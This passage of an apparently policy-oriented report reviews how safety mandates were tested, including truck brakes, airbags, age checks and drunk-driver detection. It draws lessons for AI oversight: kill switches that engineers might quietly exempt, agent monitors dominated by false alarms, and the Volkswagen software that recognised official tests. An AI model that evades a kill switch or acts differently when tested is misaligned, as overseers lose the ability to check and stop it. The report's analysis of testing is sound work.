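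The court also objected to the test method. The standard defined the test track by a skid number, which measures how well the surface grips a tyre. Officials had based the required numbers on a tyre no longer in production, and the formula contained an arithmetical error. Grip changes with time and use, so a truck could pass on its maker's track and fail on the government's. NHTSA replied that it allowed for this by testing on a surface with more grip than the rule specified, but the court held that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could rely on rather than informal assurances. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice could make a similar complaint about its robustness tests, which don't specify how severe the alterations should be.

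NHTSA put part of the blame on manufacturers in its reply to a senator who had written in October 1979. It said that Standard 121 left the design open and called it unfortunate that some manufacturers had chosen faulty systems. Standard 121 was a performance standard, so it did leave the design open, but it measured only whether a truck stopped correctly on the day of the test. A manufacturer could therefore meet it with a device that failed a month later.

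### The second anti-lock mandate

After the ruling, US manufacturers largely stopped making anti-lock systems for heavy vehicles. One company's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before 1978 to about 500 in 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). European firms kept making them. A 1987 study of European fleets estimated one or two component failures a month for every 1,000 vehicles.

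Between 1988 and 1993 NHTSA ran the kind of trial it had skipped in the 1970s. It followed 200 truck tractors and 50 trailers with anti-lock brakes, and 88 tractors and 35 trailers without them, as ordinary freight companies used them. On-board recorders logged how the systems worked, and researchers regularly interviewed drivers and mechanics. The 200 tractors covered almost 40 million miles in two years.

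About 63% of these tractors needed some work on the anti-lock system because of normal use. Roughly three-quarters of the incidents were inspections or adjustments, often because a warning light had come on for no identifiable reason. Nineteen components failed, about one for every two million miles. NHTSA had used the European data to predict between 4 and 20 failures. The systems added less than 1% to the tractors' maintenance costs and less than 2% to the trailers'.

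The trial also revealed faults before they reached millions of vehicles. Mechanics had to rewire the warning lamp on 23 tractors and move valves that interfered with the driveshaft on another 12. One supplier's system accounted for 61% of the unexplained warnings. That supplier and another with a high count later modified their systems.

Truck operators were not fully convinced. The American Trucking Associations said that failure rates were higher in ordinary use than in the trial, and that NHTSA had not taken faults seriously when mechanics could fix them without new parts. The delivery company UPS also said that many new trucks left the factory with anti-lock faults. NHTSA expected these problems to decline as production grew and quality control improved. That was optimistic, because the worst problems in the 1970s had begun with mass production. The agency's stronger argument was that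 the new rule did not require aggressive front brakes, so a driver whose anti-lock system failed would normally still have ordinary brakes.

The new rule, issued in March 1995, took effect in stages from 1997 to 1999. It required antilock brakes directly, defining them as a system that measures how the wheels are turning and adjusts the brakes in response. NHTSA chose this approach because testing every combination of load, speed and road surface would have been impractical. The rule also required lamps that warn of a fault, and a companion proposal would have required operators to keep the systems working.

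Truck tractors also have to pass a road test. The driver brakes fully on a slippery curve, and the truck must stay in a 12-foot lane three times in a row. The test speed is 30 mph or 75% of the highest speed at which that truck can take the curve, whichever is lower. If the track is more slippery than intended, the truck can't take the curve as fast, so the test speed falls too. This largely solved the problem of varying grip. NHTSA did not apply the test to other vehicles, partly because it feared that some would roll over.

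The trial could show that the brakes were reliable, but 200 trucks were far too few to show whether they prevented deaths. A federal evaluation in 2010 estimated that the brakes reduced police-reported crashes of tractor-trailers by about 3%, and found no statistically significant change in fatal crashes. The same year, a petitioner asked NHTSA to end the requirement, arguing that the agency's own figures showed more fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, the agency reviewed the claims and refused. The second mandate remains in force, but a device can work reliably and still bring a smaller benefit than its supporters expected.

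### Emergency locator transmitters in small aircraft

In December 1970 Congress required most small civil aircraft to carry an emergency locator transmitter by the end of 1973. The transmitter is a radio beacon that switches itself on in a crash so that searchers can find the wreck. An aviation advisory body had completed a written standard for it in November 1970, but the standard did not ensure that the beacon would switch on in a crash and stay off in ordinary flying.

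The beacon relied on a switch meant to react to the force of an impact. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-78-5 through 12* (1978), a letter from the US transport accident investigators, many experts concluded that the switch was in effect a vibration sensor. Hard landings, slammed cabin doors and strong winds could set it off, yet one research institute estimated that it would fail to respond in 80% of survivable crashes. In 1975 and 1976, fewer than 1% of the signals reported to the Air Force's rescue centre led searchers to a crash site. Nearly 90% of the signals came from near airports.

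Problems with emergency locator transmitters lasted for years. *Current Emergency Locator Transmitter (ELT) Deficiencies and Potential Improvements Utilizing TSO-C91a ELTs* (Trudell and Dreibelbis, 1990), a report for NASA, found that the rescue centre opened 6,626 missions to locate transmitting beacons from 1984 to 1987, and that 97% were false alarms. Beacons worked in 819 of 3,270 accidents, or 25%. That figure covers only the quarter of accident reports that included information about the beacon, so it may not represent all accidents. But in 544 crashes where rescuers had to search for the aircraft, the beacon worked only 22% of the time.

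One manufacturer objected to counting every beacon that did not transmit as a failure, because some crashes were too gentle to trigger the switch. On this view, those beacons met the standard and the standard was wrong, but survivors were just as hard to find.

False alarms also made pilots lose confidence in the beacons, so some forgot or did not bother to arm them before flying. About 10% of the beacons in the 1975 and 1976 accident records were not armed and so could not have switched on automatically.

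Correcting the standard took much longer than writing it. A committee began revising it in 1975. In 1978 the accident investigators warned that nobody had tested the new crash sensors and asked for field trials of prototypes, because they feared that the second generation would repeat the first one's faults. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the improved standard in 1985 but left its use voluntary. The FAA's *Emergency Locator Transmitters* (1994) reports that fewer than 5% of potential users adopted it, despite an extensive education programme, and cites an estimate that beacon failures lead to between 23 and 58 deaths a year. From June 1994 new installations had to meet the improved standard, but owners could keep old beacons that still worked.

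The old radio frequency caused further problems. Pizza ovens and stadium scoreboards sometimes transmitted on it, as NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-07-51* (2007) notes, and a satellite could locate a beacon only to within 12 to 15 nautical miles. Newer beacons operate on 406 megahertz and send a code that identifies the aircraft, so rescuers can telephone the owner to ask whether it is missing. They are accurate to within one to three miles, which reduces the search area from 707 square nautical miles to 28, based on the larger distance in each range.

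In March 2003 an aircraft with an old beacon crashed in Massachusetts in severe cold. The beacon worked, but rescuers took more than 16 hours to find the wreck, and the pilot, who had survived the impact, died of hypothermia. The investigators concluded that a newer beacon would have brought help much sooner and might have saved him. But a 2000 law allowed owners to use either frequency, so the FAA could not require the newer one. Satellites were due to stop monitoring the old frequency in February 2009. FCC's *Aviation Radio Service*, a rule from the US communications regulator, later banned the manufacture and sale, but not the use, of beacons limited to the old frequency.

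It is uncertain how much the successive standards improved the beacons. *Emergency locator transmitters*, by the pilots' association AOPA, gives activation rates in crashes of under 25% for the original type, 73% for the 1985 type and 81% to 83% for the newest. But Trudell and Dreibelbis forecast the same 73% in 1990 from a panel of experts' estimates, so AOPA may be presenting a forecast as a measured result.

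In 2015, 45 years after Congress made emergency locator beacons compulsory, NASA crash-tested three Cessna 172s carrying several beacon systems each, according to *Emergency Locator Transmitter System Performance During Three Full-Scale General Aviation Crash Tests*. Most of the systems worked, but some did not activate, and engineers could not always find out why. The project's manager told AOPA that beacons failed too often, in part because the performance specifications were still inadequate.

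### The seat-belt interlock

The seat-belt interlock worked as intended. From August 1973, new US cars without automatic crash protection would not start unless the people in the front seats fastened their belts. NHTSA meant the rule as a stopgap until airbags or automatic belts were ready. Few people wore belts, and drivers had learned to silence the earlier warning buzzer by knotting the belt or tucking it behind the seat.

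NHTSA introduced the seat belt interlock without extensive testing. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier agency-funded study, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and light, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own cars.

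The agency should have worried more about that answer. An earlier study of privately owned cars had found that the buzzer made no significant difference. People seldom tamper with a car they have rented for a few days, so the rental study was likely to overstate how well the devices would work in privately owned cars.

On the road, the interlock at first did better than the study suggested. A NHTSA survey in 19 cities found belt use of about 67% in 1974 models, which had the interlock, and about 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. Belt use then fell as owners disconnected the system or bypassed it. Automotive Fleet reported that a later survey of cars of all ages found belt use of about 20%.

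Motorists also complained to Congress. In October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The agency switched to a reminder of four to eight seconds, apparently without any evidence for that length. It then tested the reminder in rental cars in Phoenix. Belt use was 13.1% with it and 12.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reminder was still the legal requirement in 2004.

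A different kind of mandate eventually raised belt use. States began to require drivers to wear belts, starting with New York in 1984. Observed use rose from 14% that year to 62% in 1992 and 75% in 2002, according to the Transportation Research Board. Drivers could ignore these laws more easily than an interlock, but police could enforce them, and an unbelted driver could still start the car to move it out of a garage.

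The ban remained for decades after the device was gone, until Congress rewrote it in 2012. The old text, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the notes to the US Code, did not allow a carmaker to choose an interlock to meet a standard. In 2013 NHTSA refused BMW's request to use an interlock to meet some safety requirements, saying that it needed more research on whether the devices increased belt use. General Motors offered a milder version on some 2015 fleet cars, which kept the car from moving for 30 seconds instead of preventing it from starting. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that an insurance industry institute found such systems can raise belt use.

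### Airbags and the average man

Airbags worked in crashes, but the official test represented only some of the people who rode in cars. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but regulators, carmakers and others disputed a requirement for automatic protection for about 15 years, and the delay led to deaths. A 1984 rule phased in the requirement, starting with 1987 models. Carmakers could choose automatic belts or airbags, and Congress later required airbags.

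To pass the test, a car with airbags had to protect unbelted dummies the size of an average adult man in a crash into a rigid wall at up to 30 mph. To stop a man of about 170 pounds before he hit the dashboard, the bag had to inflate very quickly and with great force. If a child or a short driver sat close to the bag, it could hit them while it was still expanding and kill them in a slow crash that would otherwise have caused minor injuries. Cars could still pass because the test didn't include small dummies or dummies placed close to the airbag.

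Federal investigators attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the passengers who died were children, many of them unbelted or in rear-facing child seats. Nearly 90% of the deaths were in vehicles made before 1998.

Carmakers could not weaken the air bags, because the bags still had to protect the unbelted male dummy at 30 mph. In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use a gentler test, which imitates the forces of a crash with a sled. Most 1998 models had less powerful bags. A later federal evaluation found that the redesign cut the risk of death for children in the front seat by about 45%, without a measurable loss of protection for adults.

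In May 2000 NHTSA adopted a wider set of airbag tests, which it phased in from 2003 to 2006. They added dummies representing a small woman, a one-year-old, a three-year-old and a six-year-old. A carmaker could pass the child tests with a sensor that switched the airbag off when a child was in the seat, or with an airbag that inflated gently enough not to cause serious injury. NHTSA lowered the speed of the crash test for unbelted adults to a maximum of 25 mph, but required cars to protect small women as well as average men.

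The mandate saved many more people than it killed. The Transportation Research Board cites an estimate that airbags saved about 8,400 lives from 1987 to 2001. Subtracting all of the 290 or so deaths, including those after 2001, would still leave a net gain of about 8,100. Seat belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45%, compared with about 10% for airbags alone. The fault was in the test, which NHTSA could correct without removing airbags from cars.

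### Unproven devices, wrong tests and unwilling users

The four devices failed for different reasons, so no single kind of test would have caught all of the problems.

| Device | Cause of the trouble | Evidence that would probably have revealed it | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Unproven device | Fault counts from factory-built trucks in ordinary fleets | 22 years, from 1975 to 1997 |
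| Locator transmitters | Unproven device, with a standard that did not match real crashes | Crash tests of small aircraft, and months of ordinary flying | Over 20 years, from 1973 to 1994, and then only for new installations |
| Seat-belt interlock | User rejection | A long trial in drivers' own cars, with checks for disconnected systems | Banned after 14 months |
| Airbags | Wrong test conditions | Crash tests with small dummies close to the bag | About 10 years to the first redesign |

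An interlock could have passed thousands of laboratory trials and still annoyed drivers. A fleet trial on the scale of the truck study would probably not have revealed the airbag deaths, because they were rare compared with the number of times airbags inflated and a company's drivers are adults. To find that danger, engineers had to think of testing with a child dummy in the front seat.

An AI kill switch could be unproven, as the truck brakes were. It could also pass the wrong test, as the airbags did, if the test covers only the company's own servers. If false alarms keep stopping long jobs, engineers could come to dislike the switch and quietly exempt their own work. To detect such exemptions, a tester would have to visit some months after installation and check how many systems the switch still covers.

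## Mandates made to wait for a trial or a test method

NHTSA ran its fleet trial of truck brakes only after a court had struck down key parts of its first rule. In more recent cases, lawmakers have planned the wait from the start. They have passed a duty that begins only after a trial, barred a regulator from ordering companies to use unapproved software, or allowed a rule to be postponed if the technology is not good enough. These waits have produced useful evidence, but some have no foreseeable end.

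### Age checks in Australia

In November 2024 Australia's parliament required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The duty did not start until December 10, 2025, and in the meantime the government paid for a trial of age-checking products. Because parliament had already voted, a bad trial result could have changed how the rule worked but would not by itself have stopped it.

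The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies such products, ran the Age Assurance Technology Trial with the testing firm KJR. They scheduled tests and interviews for February 10 to April 17, 2025, and then gave vendors a month to point out errors in their provisional results. News Sniffer's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* shows that the report was delayed from June to the end of July. The government published all ten volumes a little over three months before the duty began.

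According to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, the trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. Some verified age from documents, some estimated it from a face or hand movements, and some inferred it from information a company already held. The testers graded products on a nine-step scale of technology readiness. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* reports that 21 of 29 providers of document checks and similar verification reached step 8 or 9. A high grade means that a product is finished and works in practice, but it can still get many people's ages wrong.

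Age estimation was least reliable close to the age limit. In preliminary results, face scans came within 18 months of the true age 85% of the time, according to Particle.news' *Australia’s Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable*. The other 15% or so were further out, enough for a child of fourteen and a half to pass as 16. According to Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*, the final report found that tools wrongly rejected about 8.5% of 16-year-olds, who would need another way to prove their age.

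Accuracy near the limit was also lower for non-Caucasian and female-presenting users. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation* reports that consistency between groups is improving but that Indigenous people remain underrepresented. It also reports that accuracy varied in poor conditions.

The government took the report as proof that age checks were "practical and achievable". The organisers' report, summarised in *Age Assurance Technology Trial*, found no substantial technological limitation, but it did not recommend a policy, endorse a type of product or set a pass mark. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group that opposes the checks, points out that the report does not claim to be "a final or exhaustive assessment" of long-term performance.

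The regulator's guidance, issued that September, let platforms choose their own methods and set no minimum accuracy. The trial did influence the advice to offer more than one kind of check, because errors were inevitable for users close to age 16. The law also forbids platforms from making government identity documents the only option.

In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure does not show how many children kept an account or how many adults lost one. To find out, the regulator would have to measure how well the checks work as platforms use them, for example by following a sample of teenagers. The trial tested vendors' products before platforms had used them for this purpose.

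### Accredited detection software in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to use particular software against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. The software must be "accredited", meaning that Ofcom or a body it appoints has assessed it against minimum standards of accuracy approved by a minister. For child sexual abuse material, Ofcom can instead order a company to do its best to develop or find a tool that meets those standards. The government presented accreditation as a safeguard against software that wrongly flags lawful messages.

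Ofcom began consulting in December 2024 and sent its advice to the minister in May 2026. The UK government published the final text, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on September 4, almost three years after the Act became law.

Under the draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* in Ofcom's advice (2026), a developer answers questions about its product and submits evidence. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust, 1 if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The questions cover technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. A product needs at least 80% of the points for the objective on measuring performance, 40% for every other objective, and 60% in each of the four areas and overall.

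If there are five questions about measuring performance, a product with four answers worth 5 points and one worth 1 gets 21 points out of 25, or 84%, and passes. A product with three answers worth 5 and two worth 1 gets 17, or 68%, and fails. The score depends mainly on how well the developer tested the product and documented the results. Developers must report their false positive rate, but the draft sets no limit on it. Because the developer has to show that the tool suits its intended setting, an assessor could mark down a very poor result, but would have to decide what counts as poor.

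Ofcom considered a further stage in which assessors would run competing products on the same files, but MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom decided against making such tests mandatory. The consultancy PUBLIC, in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), estimated that a scheme with independent tests would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million in its first year, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million without them. Those sums are modest for a national regulator, and the test files would be harder to obtain than the money, because few organisations may lawfully hold images of child abuse.

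Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) also explains that developers need not use common test files in their own tests because Ofcom could not easily check whether they had run the tests honestly. This concern is reasonable, and it is a strong argument for the independent tests that Ofcom dropped. The National Crime Agency had asked for a stated ratio of illegal to harmless files. Ofcom agreed that real traffic is mostly harmless but left the ratio to developers.

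Tools that nobody can use may also meet the standards. Ofcom acknowledges that "suitable technology may not currently exist". X, the social network, argued that software cannot scan encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. Ofcom replied that accreditation is a test of accuracy in the abstract, and that it would consider users' rights and privacy before ordering a particular service to use a tool.

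PUBLIC expected the scheme to take 6 to 14 months to set up and each accreditation to take another 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom started from nothing in September 2026, it could accredit the first tool between July 2027 and August 2028. Ofcom would then have to commission an expert report and hear the company's objections before issuing an order.

Ofcom is also extending detection duties, apparently through its general codes of practice, which do not depend on accreditation. Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026) reports that new duties, expected from early 2027 if Parliament approves, will require more services to look for known illegal images and some to use automated tools to find new ones. Ofcom is also considering telling certain services which technologies to use and will consult on this next year, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom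 raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The legal requirement to test first may therefore cover only a small part of the detection software that British law requires.

### Detecting drunk drivers in American cars

In November 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. Opponents call it the "kill switch law". The technology must work passively, so drivers would not have to blow into a tube. It may monitor how a person drives, detect whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or both.

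NHTSA missed the November 15, 2024 deadline for the final rule. The law allows up to three more years if a rule cannot yet meet the usual legal requirements for car safety standards, and NHTSA must report to Congress annually in the meantime. The agency explained the delay in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) and again in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), which gives no date for a rule.

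The first reason is that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. NHTSA and carmakers have funded research on breath and touch sensors since 2008. Some states are trying a version of the breath sensor in official vehicles, but drivers must direct a breath at it. Driver-monitoring cameras are more common, but most detect drowsiness or inattention.

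NHTSA also considers the error rate near the legal limit unacceptably high. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. That seems to be an understatement, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the carmakers' trade group argued in 2024 that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. Using NHTSA's trip count, it would be about 62,000 a day.

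Drunk trips are so rare that most alarms would also be false, just as a monitor of AI agents mostly flags harmless actions. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. A device that was right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers would stop about 127 million drunk trips and 227 million sober ones, so only 36% of its alarms would be correct. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim close to that accuracy.

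The test itself is another obstacle, because US law requires one objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but the agency needs to study how sensors behave inside real cars, and no production car has them. Carmakers have little reason to install the sensors before they know what test the cars must pass. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to consider features that address impaired driving in its top safety award by 2030, which may help by giving carmakers an outside incentive.

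NHTSA must also decide what the car should do. Preventing a parked car from moving is fairly simple, but stopping a moving car in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

The mandate has survived attempts to end it. The House voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against defunding the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). A repeal bill remained in committee, according to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*. Even supporters expected no decision before 2027, after which carmakers would have two or three years to install the technology. In MADD's *Traffic safety organizations to USDOT*, traffic safety groups had said they were "deeply disappointed" that the agency offered no timeline.

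### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency brake uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react in time. By the time NHTSA required these brakes, most new cars already had them because 20 carmakers had promised in 2016 to install them. This gave researchers evidence from ordinary roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that systems meant to protect pedestrians performed poorly in the dark, and asked for a rule that covered night driving.

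Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, includes the test method. A car approaches a soft target shaped like the back of another car, which may be stationary, moving slowly or braking. The car must avoid touching it at speeds of up to 62 mph. In the fastest runs the test driver also brakes, but too gently to avoid a collision. Other runs use pedestrian dummies representing adults and a child, at up to about 40 mph, and some of the adult runs take place in the dark. Two runs check for false alarms, one over a steel plate and one between two parked cars, and the car must not brake sharply in either.

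Carmakers have until September 1, 2029, to comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard, and small manufacturers have until September 1, 2030 (Nelson Mullins, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called the long lead time unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024). Manufacturers thought the rule asked too much and petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. In November 2024 the agency corrected an error in one of the pedestrian scenarios and clarified the warning signals, but refused most other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

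In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. Carrier Management (2025) quotes its claim that the requirement is "practically impossible with available technology". The carmakers also warned that cars able to stop from such speeds would have to brake early enough to surprise the drivers behind them. This second objection is serious, and the two false alarm runs would not settle it because they do not measure how following drivers react. The objection about available technology is weaker, since carmakers had more than five years to improve on what was available in 2024.

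The new administration then postponed the rule's effective date to March 2025 for review, which did not itself change the 2029 deadline. Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* reports that NHTSA announced later in 2025 it would propose moving the deadline back two years. The new deadline would be September 2031 for most carmakers.

NHTSA has also delayed changes to its voluntary five-star ratings by a year. Manufacturers had complained that it had not published the test procedures for pedestrian crashes, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

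### Exhaust limits set before the device existed

Congress took the opposite approach to car exhaust, setting a standard that no car on sale could meet. The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. Six months later, EPA set the limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and prescribed the test. The rule was technology-forcing, but carmakers knew exactly what they had to achieve and how EPA would measure it.

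Congress had reason to distrust the industry's pace. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of emission controls, and the companies settled. But Congress also let EPA delay the limits by one year if, among other conditions, companies had tried in good faith and effective technology was not available.

Five manufacturers, including Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, asked for the delay in 1972, and EPA refused. Its evidence covered 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had met them after 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. EPA filled the gap with a prediction:

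emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on the factor. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, EPA used an average of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. To meet the limit at 50,000 miles, a car could emit 0.51 grams at 4,000 miles under EPA's factor, but only about 0.16 under the Academy's. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising device, so EPA combined the company's engine data with results from converters used mainly on Ford cars.

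In February 1973, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the decision back to EPA. It accepted that EPA could predict progress, but held that the agency had to show that its method was reliable enough to outweigh the manufacturers' test results. The judges also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. A year's delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits had already cut emissions sharply. If EPA refused the delay and its prediction failed, it would have to relax the limits at the last minute. Ford, whose technology was ahead, could then be left with cars that met a stricter limit but drove worse than its rivals'.

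Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess "dynamometer extrapolations". He would have required EPA to let critics challenge its method before it decided.

EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (April 1973) granted the year's delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Manufacturers met them on most 1975 models by fitting catalytic converters, in which exhaust gases react on a thin layer of metals such as platinum to form mainly carbon dioxide and water. Leaded petrol ruins the metal, so EPA also required fuel suppliers to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

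The emissions test did not cover sulfuric acid. EPA hearings established that converters produced it, according to a White House (1975) statement, and concern about the acid contributed to a further delay. Later measurements on roads eased the concern. After more postponements, the original hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models.

### What the waits gained and cost

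| Case | Gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks, Australia | Error rates near the age limit, known before the duty began | About a year between law and duty; no minimum accuracy came of it |
| Accredited detection software, UK | A safeguard against orders to use untested tools | No accredited tool three years after the Act |
| Drunk-driver detection, US | No mass stopping of sober drivers by unreliable sensors | No rule, no finished test and no date |
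| Emergency braking, US | Road experience, and a rule aimed at known weaknesses | At least five years from rule to duty, perhaps seven |
| Exhaust limits, US | Time to fit converters, with interim limits in force | Full limits five to six years late |

The delay to drunk-driver detection has probably caused few deaths so far. If NHTSA had met its November 2024 deadline, carmakers would still have needed two or three years to comply, and the first equipped cars would be arriving about now. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the legal limit. Each year's new cars make up roughly one in twenty cars on American roads, so a perfect device on one year's models might prevent up to about 600 deaths a year. The real number would be lower, because no device is perfect and drunk drivers may be more likely to drive older cars. The number of preventable deaths would grow with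 each further model year sold without the device.

NHTSA estimated that its emergency braking standard would save at least 360 lives a year. If it postpones the deadline by two years, two more years' worth of cars could be sold without the better brakes, and roughly 700 more people could die over the time those cars are in use. Some manufacturers will probably meet the standard early, which would reduce that number. The delay would be justified only if the extra time prevented a comparable number of crashes caused by unnecessary braking.

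## Who carries out the tests

Regulators divide the work of testing in several ways. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards, and NHTSA buys a few from dealers to check them. In Britain, assessors will score the evidence that developers of detection software submit. There are four main arrangements for AI mechanisms: the company certifies its own mechanism, the company hires an outside assessor, the state licenses or assigns assessors, or the state runs the test.

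| Arrangement | Incentive problem | Access to the system | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company certifies itself | It gains from a pass and may never pay for a missed fault | Complete | A test team in every company, and officials to check some results |
| Company hires an assessor | A strict assessor may lose the client | Whatever the contract allows | Many skilled assessors |
| State licenses or assigns assessors | With a licence alone, the company still chooses; assignment removes most of this pressure | The law can set a minimum | Skilled assessors and a licensing office |
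| State runs the test | Officials may face political pressure to approve or to delay | The law can compel it | Specialist staff, computing power and secure storage |

Access matters as much as independence. An assessor who sees only documents can confirm that a company has a written shutdown procedure. To find out whether the procedure works, the assessor must be able to order a shutdown at a time they choose and check what is still running.

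### Truck logging devices

Federal rules generally limit American truckers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day. Since December 2017, most have had to record their hours with an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and notes when the truck is moving. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) wrote the technical requirements and published a test procedure, but makers certified their own devices and did not have to use the procedure. A safety consultant in Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) says that the makers "put themselves on the list initially".

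FMCSA has since removed many of the devices. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* reports 38 revocations in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024. Bulk Transporter's count was higher, at 62 new entries on the revoked list by early December, possibly because that list includes devices that makers withdrew themselves. The pace rose late in the year, with 14 devices removed between mid-October and early December, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025). FMCSA removed another 12 in a single day in May 2026.

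Carelessness probably explains some of the failures, but makers can also profit from a bad device. A trucking company that wants its drivers to exceed the legal hours may prefer a log that somebody can edit. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports sworn statements by drivers at one 200-truck fleet that their device came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. Two of the devices removed that May had the same address and owner as the device in those allegations. Watermarks have a similar problem, because some paying users of text generators would prefer text that no detector can recognise.

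When a device fails, its customers have to deal with the consequences. FMCSA's *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025) gives trucking companies 60 days to replace five revoked electronic logging devices and tells them to use paper logs or logging software in the meantime.

Gallagher reports in *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* that US transport accident investigators warned FMCSA in 2024 to tighten its requirements against fake logs. FMCSA announced a new vetting process in December 2025, eight years after the electronic logging mandate took effect. According to CDLLife, officials check a maker's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, revoked and pending devices. These checks should make it harder for a banned vendor to return under a new name, but they are less likely to reveal a hidden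 service for editing logs. An investigator could look for one by posing as a customer and asking for it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Even an honest, independent tester can get a false result. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, and the driver follows a prescribed speed pattern. The software checked for signs like these and ran the full emission controls when it found them. On the road it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

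In the United States, carmakers ran the emissions tests themselves, and the EPA repeated some of them. In Europe, carmakers chose and paid the laboratory, and a national authority approved the result. Volkswagen's cars passed under both systems. A laboratory picked at random by the state would probably have passed them too, because it would have run the same driving pattern on the same kind of rollers.

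A small research project exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013, using portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty instruments could not explain the difference.

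The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update the software, but California's regulator measured them again and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software. The engineers had not needed Volkswagen's permission to test the cars, because anybody can buy or rent one.

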